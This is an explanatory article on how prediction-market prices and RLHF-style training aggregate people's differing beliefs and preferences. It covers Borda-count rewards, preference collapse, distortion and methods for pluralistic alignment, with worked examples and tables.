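A negative *x* means betting against the event. Traders bet more when their beliefs are further from the price *p*, and in proportion to their wealth. Purchases on the two sides must balance, so all the values of *x* add up to zero. This happens when *p* equals the wealth-weighted mean belief.

If the townspeople have equal wealth, the price is now 0.54 instead of 0.40. If each of the forty optimists has three times as much money as each pessimist, the price rises to 0.70, though nobody's belief has changed. Richer people's utilities similarly count for more in Negishi's model of ordinary markets.

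Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tested other assumptions about attitudes to risk. When beliefs were moderately spread out, the price was usually within a percentage point of the mean belief, and Manski's assumptions consistently gave the largest gaps between the two. They then compared market prices with forecasts from an online contest in which about 1,320 people per game estimated American football teams' chances of winning. Prices were close to the average forecast. Where they differed, prices were further from 0.50, whereas risk-neutral betting would have pulled them towards it.

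These contestants were not the people trading in the market, and the researchers left out the roughly 40 per cent who often gave probabilities of zero or one. The comparison still makes Manski's assumptions look unrealistic for ordinary sports betting. It is less reassuring about questions that divide people into two groups that are far apart, as the park does.

A price may also forecast well without matching the average belief. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) made this point in reply to Manski, and added that he had not shown that any other way of combining people's information predicts better. This is a fair defence of using prices as forecasts, but it doesn't justify treating them as surveys of what people think.

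### Who moves the price?

Even a wealth-weighted average would give every trader's view some weight. In large prediction markets, a few very active traders account for most of the money. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) examines $338 million of purchases on the American exchange Kalshi in the month before the 2024 presidential election. About 86 per cent of the traders were men and half were under 30. The table groups them by how often they traded.

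| Number of trades | Share of traders | Share of volume | Share of presidential bets favouring Trump | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 27% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 56% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 59% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 68% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 64% | +1.5% |

Most of the money in the market came from areas that voted heavily for Harris, although critics had argued that the market favoured Trump because its traders did. Among people who made ten or fewer trades, those from more Republican areas bet more on Republicans. Among those who made more than 100 trades, who supplied 93 per cent of the volume, local politics had no relationship with which side they took. Crane and Strumpf see this as evidence for the marginal-trader hypothesis, that a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price even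 though most traders have familiar biases. Economists studying the Iowa Electronic Markets proposed the hypothesis in 1992.

Kalshi's forecasts were also more accurate than those of the three leading poll-based models. On a score where 0 is perfect and always forecasting 50 per cent would get 0.25, Kalshi averaged 0.185 for the national race, while the models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. This is limited evidence because the thirty days of forecasts cover only one result, and the seven battleground states don't add seven independent tests, since Trump won them all. Kalshi did worse than the FiveThirtyEight model on 24 races for the House of Representatives, where people had traded only $236,000.

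Limits on betting seem to make traders' political loyalties matter more. PredictIt, another American exchange, capped each trader at $850 per contract in 2016. Registered Republicans there placed 58 per cent of their shares on Trump, compared with 36 per cent for registered Democrats. A cap gives people more equal influence, but Crane and Strumpf argue that it also stops profit-seeking traders from correcting others' mistakes.

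Trading is just as concentrated on the blockchain-based market Polymarket. Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026), in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, found that 1 per cent of Polymarket's 3.1 million accounts were responsible for 79 per cent of trading. But the heaviest traders may not be the best informed. The finance researcher Roberto Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, describes a study of 1.7 million accounts in which about 3 per cent made persistent profits and were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. The rest produced most of the trading without making prices more accurate, and their losses paid for the winners' profits. According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), the study also identified 1,950 accounts that may have traded on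 non-public information.

A large bet is not a dependable sign of knowledge. Klement's *A fundamental flaw of prediction markets* reports on a 2026 study of 5,456 Kalshi and Polymarket markets. Traders who placed the largest bets did worse than those who placed the smallest, and lost money on basketball games and on what companies would mention in earnings calls. Wolfers and Zitzewitz had suggested that weighting beliefs by wealth might improve forecasts if good forecasters grow richer over time. The Kalshi election data fit that idea, but this study's results don't.

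### When pessimists cannot bet

In a prediction market, someone who thinks an event is unlikely can buy the opposite contract. In the stock market, someone who thinks a share is overpriced has to sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. This can be expensive or impossible. The economist Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when it is, prices reflect only the most optimistic investors. According to *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (Bart and Masse, 1981), the main condition is that these optimists can buy all the available shares.

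Suppose a company has 20 shares and a hundred investors, each of whom will buy one share if it costs less than they think it is worth. Their valuations run evenly from $40 to $60, with an average of $50. Without short selling, the 20 most optimistic investors own all the shares, and the price is about $56. If the valuations ran evenly from $20 to $80 instead, the greater disagreement would raise the price to about $68, even though the average would still be $50.

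Short selling lets the pessimists affect the price too. If everyone who thought the shares were overpriced could short one, the price in the first case would fall to about $48. At that price, 60 investors would own the 20 original shares and another 40 that the pessimists had borrowed and sold.

If Miller is right, shares that investors disagree about should start out too expensive and do badly later. Researchers have tested this by measuring disagreement as the spread of analysts' earnings forecasts. *Divergence of opinions, short sales, and asset prices*, a thesis, reports that earlier studies found low later returns for shares with widely spread forecasts. But analysts may disagree most about companies with especially uncertain prospects, and that uncertainty could affect returns in other ways. Sensible buyers might also realise that the pessimists are missing from the market and offer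 less, which would reduce or remove the overpricing.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Unrepresentative traders can still produce good forecasts because beliefs about an event turn out to be right or wrong, and traders who are wrong lose money. Preferences have no similar test. Someone who wants more parks isn't mistaken, and a market can't show that they should want fewer.

The economist Robin Hanson uses this difference in futarchy, a system of government he proposes in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013). Voters would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement. Traders would then bet on how high the measure would be with and without a proposed policy, and the government would adopt the policy if market prices implied that it would raise welfare. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson said that democracy combines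 values and information, and that he wanted to change how it handles information but "leave the value part alone".

The forecasts would have to be good enough to govern by. Kalshi's poor results on House races suggest that forecasts from markets with little money in them may not be, and many policies might attract little trading. Someone who stood to gain a lot from a policy might also accept losses on bets that made it look better. Hanson and others have argued that informed traders would correct the distorted prices and profit from doing so. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) cites this work, but it also cites a more recent experiment in which deliberate trades moved prices and the changes didn't quickly reverse.

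Even perfect forecasts would not settle the townspeople's original disagreement, because the town would still have to vote on which welfare measure to use. Option 5 would score best on a measure that weighted everyone's losses equally, and option 9 would score best on one that gave double weight to the people at 9.

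## What does training on human comparisons add up to?

Under futarchy, the town would still have to vote on what to maximise. Developers who train a chatbot with RLHF make the same kind of choice, usually without a vote. In the simplest case, they combine people's preferences by the Borda count. Strong training can then make the chatbot give the Borda winner almost every time.

### From comparisons to a trained model

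*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says that all the leading AI laboratories use RLHF, and *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) still calls it the dominant technique. Developers first fine-tune a general language model on good example answers, then use this starting model to generate the pairs of answers that people compare. After fitting the reward model to these comparisons, they train the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The trained model's probabilities of giving each possible answer are called its policy.

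To fit the rewards, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer *y* a reward *r(y)* and assumes that

*probability of preferring y to z = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))*

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. The same formula described voters who make mistakes, but here everyone is assumed to share the same rewards, so disagreements count as mistakes too. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites two early projects in which the people comparing answers disagreed with each other or with the researchers 23 and 37 per cent of the time, which is a lot of disagreement to attribute to mistakes.

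Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that it leads to the same policy under the idealised conditions that most of this theory assumes.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

Suppose developers have unlimited data, compare every pair of answers equally often, and use a reward model that can give each answer any score. Let *P(y, z)* be the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*, and write *σ(t)* for 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)). Raising *r(y)* improves the fit if *y* wins more often than the model predicts, and worsens it if *y* wins less often. At the best fit, the actual and predicted wins must therefore match for every answer:

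*Σ P(y, z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z))*

Both sums run over all the rivals *z*. The left side is *y*'s Borda score, up to a constant factor. Now add ½ to each side, as if *y* had also tied with itself. The right side becomes *f(r(y))*, where

*f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z))*

and the sum runs over every answer, including *y*. This function is the same for all the answers, and it rises with *t*. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

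Halpern and colleagues trace the matching condition to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in a 1929 paper on ranking tournament players. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied the result to RLHF.

Suppose the hundred townspeople compare three answers to a question about parks, at positions 2, 5 and 9. The answer at 2 wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with 5 and 55 per cent of those with 9, so its average win rate is 0.475. The answer at 5 averages 0.575 and the one at 9 averages 0.45. These are the Borda points from the town's vote (95, 115 and 90) divided by 200. The best-fitting rewards are about −0.07, 0.20 and −0.13. They reproduce each answer's average, but none of the head-to-head results exactly. For example, they predict that 57 per cent of people prefer 5 to 2, when 60 per cent do.

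Halpern and colleagues add that many developers replace a split vote on a pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. The rewards then follow Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head wins. The answer at 5 wins under that rule too. But in the earlier election with 21 voters, B won the Borda count while C won every head-to-head contest, so replacing split votes with the majority's choice can change the winner.

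### How the spread disappears

If training reaches its ideal solution, the policy is

*π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(k × r(y)) / Z*

Here *π₀(y)* is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y*, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. *k* measures how strongly the model is optimised, and is higher when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker. Suppose the starting model already matches the town, giving the three answers 40, 15 and 45 per cent of the time.

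| Strength of optimisation (*k*) | Answer at 2 | Answer at 5 | Answer at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 40.0% | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 39.3% | 19.3% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 30.8% | 44.4% | 24.8% |
| 10 | 14.1% | 77.8% | 8.1% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.4% | 0.4% |

The rewards of the answers at 5 and 2 differ by only 0.27, but at a strength of 20 that gap multiplies the odds between them by more than 200. Xiao and colleagues call this kind of loss "preference collapse". They point out that with no penalty, if people comparing two answers split 51 to 49, the model always gives the majority's answer.

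The penalty slows the collapse, but it also makes the policy depend on the starting model. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer tea to coffee, but the starting model suggests coffee 90 per cent of the time. If *k* is 1 and the reward model matches the 60–40 split exactly, the trained model still suggests coffee 86 per cent of the time, and more data on people's preferences would not change this.

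Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided starting models are by generating pairs of answers with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In many pairs, the starting model was far more likely to give one answer than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest length may be the reason, since the probability of an exact sequence of words shrinks rapidly as the sequence gets longer. If so, the imbalance may exaggerate the loss of opinions, because a model can word the same view in many ways.

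### Nash learning chooses the same answer

Nash learning from human feedback does without rewards. In this method, two policies play a game in which each gives an answer and people choose the one they prefer. Training aims for the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

*choose π to maximise the minimum, over all π′, of P(π beats π′)*

Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the solution is a maximal lottery, a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats on average. When majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery has to mix answers. For Ana, Ben and Cho, it would give the park, the pool and the library a one-third chance each. But if there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the town, a policy that always answers 5 beats any policy that sometimes answers 2 or 9, so Nash learning also settles on 5.

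This may be a good outcome. If the model has to give everyone the same answer, 5 is the closest to the townspeople on average. Drawing answers in proportion to first choices would preserve the spread but would leave people further from the result on average, as the random ballot does. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Critics reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Both descriptions fit the town. The model would stop giving the answers that 85 people like best, but the average person would be better off if each step matters equally to everyone.

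### What comparisons can't reveal

In the earlier vote between a pool and a library, people who cared more chose more consistently, so the count partly reflected how much they cared. But consistency can't exceed 100 per cent. Someone with a utility gap of 3 between two answers chooses their favourite 95 per cent of the time. Someone with a gap of 10 cares more than three times as much, but chooses their favourite only about five percentage points more often.

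Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a case where this leads to the wrong answer. Seventy per cent of users get a utility of 1 from a new answer, and the other 30 per cent lose *M*. Everyone gets 0 from the existing answer. If *M* is 10, the new answer lowers average utility by 2.3. But it wins

*0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.00005 = 51.2 per cent*

of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks it higher. It would win almost as many if *M* were a million. A population in which everybody gained 0.047 from the new answer would produce the same percentage, so no method could use these comparisons alone to tell a small benefit for everyone from a disaster for three people in ten.

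*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that this problem remains with just two people, two answers and unlimited comparisons. For any method of estimating average utility, there are preferences that make its error as large as you like.

Asking each person more questions can help. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population of indifferent people from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, since both produce a tie. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people hold each set of preferences. The time someone takes to choose may also show how strongly they feel, but standard comparison datasets don't record it.

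### How much welfare can training lose?

Gölz and colleagues measured the possible loss using distortion, with the trained policy in place of an election winner. They assumed that each user follows their own Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1. As before, a higher *β* means fewer mistakes. At a *β* of 10, someone whose utilities for two answers differ by 0.1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. The table gives approximate results for large values of *β* and unlimited data.

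| Method | Distortion if the policy can be anything | Distortion if the policy must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, with one comparison per user | *β*/2 | *β*/2 |
| Nash learning | *β*/2 | *β*/2 |
| RLHF | Between *β* and *β*²/4 | Can grow exponentially with *β* |

To see why no method can do better than *β*/2, suppose *β* is 10 and 1 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other. The other 99 per cent get nothing from A and about 0.002 from each of the other answers. A's average utility is 0.01, five times as high as any other answer's. But the majority's slight preference against A offsets the minority's strong preference for it, so every comparison is a 50–50 tie. If there are many answers, a method has little chance of finding A.

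RLHF's exponential losses arise in a different way. Suppose *β* is still 10, and nearly all users get a utility of 1 from answer C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B. Two users in every ten thousand like only B. Almost every comparison involving A or B is against C, and both nearly always lose. B loses slightly less often because a few users like it, so it gets a higher reward than A, although A's average utility is 500 times as high. This does no harm if the model can learn to answer C. If the starting model almost never answers C, however, and training must keep the policy close to the starting model, RLHF can only favor A or B, and it favors B because of the higher reward.

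In this example, the answers that people compare are very different from the ones the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), whose subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". They studied a version of RLHF that clips rewards to limit how extreme they can be, and kept the assumption that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model. They found that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch, not from RLHF itself. Their result uses a limit, *B*, on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model. In a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows roughly in proportion to *β* × *B*. With no mismatch, it grows in proportion to *β*, the best possible rate.

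This is a substantial defence of RLHF because the two distributions match in the standard procedure, where people compare answers from the starting model. They may not match if developers reuse old comparisons or collect answers from several different models, which Procaccia and colleagues say they often do. The guarantee is also modest, since with a *β* of 10 even the best possible method could deliver only a fifth of the achievable average utility in the worst case. Results can be much better in ordinary cases, and RLHF finds the best single answer in the town example.

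### Following the majority on each pair

Aouad and colleagues propose a correction. They show that standard RLHF in effect gives less weight to people with strong preferences when utility is linear in an answer's features and those features are normally distributed. Someone who chooses an answer with probability *p* has a weight based on *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for a person who is completely undecided and about 0.01 for one who is 99 per cent sure.

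Their sign estimator trains the reward model to predict only which of two answers most people prefer, rather than the percentage who prefer each. This gives the same ranking as average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that a difference in one direction is as common as an equally large difference in the other. In simulations with artificial users based on real people, the method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent, even though the simulations did not assume symmetry.

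But the sign estimator still chooses the new answer in the example in which 30 per cent of users lose heavily, because that answer wins 51.2 per cent of comparisons. The estimator works under symmetry for the same reason that the median equals the mean in a symmetric distribution, but a small group with intense preferences makes the distribution asymmetric.

### Unanimous preferences and repeated answers

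Unlike the Borda count, real reward models can rank one answer below another even if everyone prefers the first, because they have to calculate rewards from an answer's features instead of giving each answer a separate score.

Suppose a reward model adds up points for accuracy and length. Everyone values accuracy a little but cares much more about length, which 60 per cent of people like and 40 per cent dislike. Developers collect two kinds of comparison. In one, the longer answer is five steps longer and equally accurate. In the other, it is one step longer but one step less accurate. Sixty per cent of people choose the longer answer both times, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.405 in the Bradley–Terry model. Five steps of length are therefore worth 0.405, or 0.08 each. One step of length minus one step of accuracy is also worth 0.405, so a step of accuracy is worth −0.32. The reward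 model penalises accuracy, although everybody wants more of it. Adding a few comparisons between answers that differ very slightly in accuracy would barely change the fit, even if everyone chose the more accurate one.

Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Luise Ge and others that failures like this can occur with a wide range of fitting methods when rewards are linear in an answer's features, as they are when developers train only the last layer of a neural network reward model. Later work extended the result to more flexible models. Perfect agreement is rare, but if a method can overrule everyone at once, there is little assurance that it will respect weaker agreement.

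Submitting the same proposal twice can also change which option standard RLHF rewards most. Ana, Ben and Cho's preferences form a cycle, so the park, pool and library each have an average win rate of 50 per cent. Suppose their preferences stay the same, but someone submits the library proposal again in slightly different words, and people choose between the two versions at random. The pool's average rises to 56 per cent because it usually beats the library, while the park's falls to 44 per cent because it usually loses to the library. The pool now gets the highest reward.

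Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, which could easily skew a reward model by accident. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward models are not robust to near-copies and propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. In a test on one prompt, with language models standing in for people, near-copies changed the standard rewards much more than the weighted ones. Developers still have to decide which answers count as similar, and a computer may rate two answers as similar when they differ only by the word "not" and mean opposite things.

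Gölz and colleagues point out that public leaderboards of AI systems can have a related problem. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between answers from two anonymous systems, and it tests new and highly ranked systems more often than others. A system's rank can therefore depend on which systems it is compared with, as well as on how useful people find it.

### Averaging people's values

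Developers could instead learn a separate model of each person's preferences and average the models. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for the Moral Machine, a project in which millions of people said whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. They represented each person's preferences as a vector, a list of weights on features such as the number and age of the people at risk. The car would use the average vector to score its options.

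*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies what happens when a majority and a minority have different vectors. It assumes that the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. The angle between the two vectors then determines how often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees the groups disagree on half of all pairs of options, and at 180 degrees they disagree on every pair. The table shows how often a minority of 30 per cent gets its way when the groups disagree.

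| Angle between the groups' vectors | Share of decisions in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always gets less than its proportional share, and it loses most when disagreement is greatest. When the two groups' vectors point in opposite directions, averaging in the minority's only shortens the majority's, which doesn't change how it ranks anything. Misreporting makes this worse, because whatever the minority reports, the majority can report a vector that brings the average exactly to its own true preferences. Feffer and colleagues show that if the two groups' reports ever stop changing, the majority wins every dispute.

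Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose averaging the angles instead. With two groups of 70 and 30 per cent whose vectors are 90 degrees apart, the angular mean is 27 degrees from the majority's vector and 63 from the minority's, so the minority wins exactly 30 per cent of disputes. Under the same assumption about directions, they prove that, for any number of groups, each group agrees with the system on at least its proportional share of all pairs of options, including those that nobody disputes.

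This guarantee applies to the long-run average. No fixed set of weights can ensure proportionality within every small batch of decisions, but the shortfall shrinks quickly as batches grow. In three real datasets, people's preferences were similar enough that ordinary averaging also met the standard. When Baharav and colleagues selected groups of people who disagreed more, the angular mean did substantially better than ordinary averaging, and a rule that can adjust its rankings from one batch to the next did better still.

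## Can a model's training keep disagreement instead of averaging it?

Averaging the townspeople's views on parks gives a chatbot one ranking of answers for everyone, even though it could answer the people at 2, 5 and 9 differently. Pluralistic alignment means training or deploying AI so that it reflects several conflicting viewpoints instead of a single aggregate. A model can succeed at one way of doing this and fail at the others.

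### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three targets:

- **Overton pluralism:** one answer presents every reasonable view. Asked about parks, the model would explain the case for 2, for 5 and for 9. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model takes whichever view the user or the situation calls for. Someone who wants to argue for 9 gets help arguing for 9.
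- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. It would answer 2 in 40 per cent of conversations, 5 in 15 per cent and 9 in 45 per cent.

An Overton answer suits someone who wants advice or hasn't decided. It must be fairly long, and somebody must judge which views are reasonable. If they include too many, the answer makes fringe views look as credible as well-supported ones. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that ordinary training already achieves some of this pluralism, since long answers usually mention a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to include multiple perspectives deliberately.

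Steerability suits personal assistants and writing tools. Developers still have to choose which views users may ask for, and a model told to answer as a member of a broad group may produce a stereotype.

Distributional pluralism suits simulations of a population, such as a trial run of a survey. It needs a specific population to match, and a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers should specify whose judgments they are using, whether everyone's, one country's or a smaller group's.

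Matching proportions is the wrong target for questions of fact. Suppose 30 per cent of a population believed that antibiotics cure colds. A chatbot that matched them would give that answer to 30 per cent of users who asked, and some might act on it. The same output would be correct in a simulated survey, where researchers want to know what people believe. Sorensen and colleagues reserve Overton pluralism for questions without an established correct answer, where the evidence is inconclusive or large parts of the population disagree. Even on those questions, a model that matches proportions will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, unless developers rule out some answers first.

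### How narrow are models' answers now?

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison between people's values and models' answers in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests. Some answers differed in whether they expressed traditional or secular values, and others in whether they put security or self-expression first. For example, a reply to a grieving person might draw on their faith or avoid religion.

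People's answers varied widely in every country, but those of the 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested did not. In English, almost all the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and only 41 per cent of people's scores fell within the models' range. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and security-minded answers.

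This narrowness also affects training. If a model offers people no religious answer to choose, their choices can't show who would have wanted one. When models wrote four answers independently, on average 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional one. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 60 per cent. Standard training methods then captured a much wider range of preferences. One model with this instruction produced better training data than 21 models answering independently.

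Those models are now more than a year old. More recent studies measure whether models resemble one another, not whether they cover people's values. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the passages that 18 models and ordinary readers picked out of 120 web documents. The median agreement score was 0.093 between two models and 0.040 between readers. Newer models were more alike, with pairs from 2024 scoring 0.056 and pairs from 2026 scoring 0.178.

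The evidence is weaker for creative writing. A 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and others called language models an "Artificial Hivemind" and used metaphors about time as its main example. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 models and found that 80.5 per cent of 750 answers compared time to a river. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics it tested, and the 2025 paper did not measure how often people would choose a river. Prompting also made the answers more varied, so the models could produce alternatives they rarely offered by default. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) found more agreement between models than chance would produce on 93 of 100 open-ended prompts, although some of those prompts left little room for different answers.

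### Estimating how many people hold each view

A developer who wants a model to match the town needs to know how many people prefer each answer. Standard comparison data don't show this, because different populations can produce the same percentages.

The town's comparisons would look exactly the same if it contained these hundred people instead:

- 40 who rank the options 2, 9, 5
- 15 who rank them 5, 2, 9
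- 40 who rank them 5, 9, 2
- 5 who rank them 9, 5, 2

All three head-to-head results stay the same, but the number of people who put option 5 first rises from 15 to 55, and the number who put option 9 first falls from 45 to 5. Nobody could tell the two towns apart from head-to-head results, however many they collected.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use the comparisons to limit the possibilities. Everyone whose favourite is option 9 must prefer it to every rival, so that group can't be larger than option 9's worst head-to-head share, which is 45 per cent. If *u(y)* is the worst share for answer *y*, their method gives that answer with probability

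*π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(z)*

where the sum covers all the answers.

| Answer | People whose favourite it is | Largest possible group, *u* | Probability under this method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 28.6% |
| 5 | 15% | 55% | 39.3% |
| 9 | 45% | 45% | 32.1% |

The compromise gets more than its share because the data are consistent with a large group liking it best. The people at 2 and the people at 9 still each get 71 per cent of the probability that strict proportionality would give them. Standard RLHF with strong optimisation would give them almost none.

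Kim and colleagues prove that the method satisfies four axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** an answer never becomes less likely because someone ranks it higher.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, the method favours it.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** every group's favourite gets at least a certain fraction of the group's share of the population. The fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the *u* values, so developers can calculate it from the data.
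- **Population-bounded manipulability:** by misreporting its preferences, a group can't raise its favourite's probability above a limit that depends on the group's size. In the worst case, the limit is halfway between its share and 100 per cent.

Suppose the people at 9 pretend to rank answer 2 above answer 5. The probability of answer 9 rises from 32 to 39 per cent, and in this case no false ranking could take it above 45 per cent, their true share. They would still regret the lie if they care how far the chosen answer is from 9, because the probability of answer 2 rises to 48 per cent. The axiom covers only a group's favourite answer, not its preferences among the others.

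The guarantee can be weak when there are many answers. With *M* answers, no method based on these comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/*M* of its proportional share. With twenty answers, that is a tenth of its share. Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing a Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues adjust the balance between the two with a parameter *s*, multiplying each *u* by *e^(su)*. At *s* = 10, the town's model would give answer 5 about 68 per cent of the time, and as *s* grows it would eventually give only that answer.

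In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method's most proportional setting gave every film at least 49 per cent of the share proportional to its number of fans. RLHF and Nash learning each gave at least one group's favourite no chance of being recommended. But people preferred RLHF's recommendations to a randomly chosen film 78 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the proportional method.

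Training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, gave mixed results. When groups preferred different writing styles, the worst-served group got 50 per cent of its share, up from 38 per cent under direct preference optimisation. When groups wanted different levels of expertise, it got 14 per cent, up from 13. Another language model, GPT-4.1, supplied the comparisons and judged which group each answer suited, so these results are weak evidence about real users.

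### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep the disagreement at an earlier stage of training. They replace the single reward model with a small collection, or ensemble, in which each model has a weight and the weights add up to one. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every two answers *y* and *z*,

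*total weight of reward models that prefer y to z = share of people who prefer y to z*

Three reward models would be perfectly calibrated if they ranked the answers as the people at 2, 5 and 9 do and had weights of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45, but so would four that matched the alternative town. Calibration therefore doesn't guarantee the right number of first choices. Halpern and colleagues say that fixing this would take richer data, such as people's favourites from larger sets.

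Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble can be computationally intractable, even for a single question with exact percentages. A good approximation needs few models, for the same reason that an opinion poll needs few people. If 25 people drawn at random each supplied a reward model, the ensemble's expected average squared error would be at most 0.01, or a typical error of about ten percentage points. Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove reward models with extreme preferences without losing much accuracy.

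Their training method adds reward models one at a time. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to B, and the first model ranks A higher. On its own, that model represents the split as 100 to 0, which is 40 points too high for A. The second model trains on the remaining errors, which pushes it towards ranking B higher for this pair. The method then recalculates all the weights and repeats the process. It doesn't require data on who made each comparison, but it does require several people to judge the same pair, and it can't use datasets that keep only the majority's choice.

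Halpern and colleagues tried this on four datasets. They compared each ensemble with the best possible single ranking, which always matches the majority and so has a squared error of 0.16 on a 60–40 split. Ensembles of two to four models did better than that ranking on new prompts for all four datasets, and the improvement levelled off at around six models. One dataset used scores from other models instead of human judgments. The reward models in each ensemble also ranked new answers differently, but the experiment only used them to select among existing answers and did not train a separate chatbot on each.

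A developer with such an ensemble could train one version of the chatbot per reward model and use these versions for any of the three kinds of pluralism. The system could show users an answer from every version, pick the version that suits each user, or draw one at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues suggest random draws for creative work, where repetition is unwanted. For highly contested or sensitive questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than matching the population's mix of views.

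### Giving different groups different answers

Proportional answers still give many people an answer that isn't their favourite. If the town's chatbot drew each answer at random in proportion to first choices, someone at 5 would get their favourite only 15 per cent of the time. The model can do better if it knows something about the user.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give an example in which half of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, and the other half get the reverse. Any lottery that is the same for everyone gives an average utility of ½. If the system can tell the two types apart, it can give everyone their favourite and raise the average to 1. Distortion, measured against the best single lottery, is then ½. A value below 1 means the model gives higher average utility than any policy that treats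 all users the same.

Real groups overlap, which makes the problem harder. One person may be a parent, a coffee expert and over sixty, but still gets only one answer. Training separately on every combination of ten groups could mean solving 1,024 problems, most with very little data.

Groupwise learning from human feedback keeps a separate lottery over answers, and a weight, for each group. When a user arrives, the system mixes the lotteries of all the groups that person belongs to. In the main version, it draws one answer from this mixture and another at random, then asks the user which they prefer. In the lottery of each of the user's groups, it then moves probability towards the winner and away from the loser. A group's weight rises if its own lottery would have done better than the mixture. The final policy averages the mixtures from every round.

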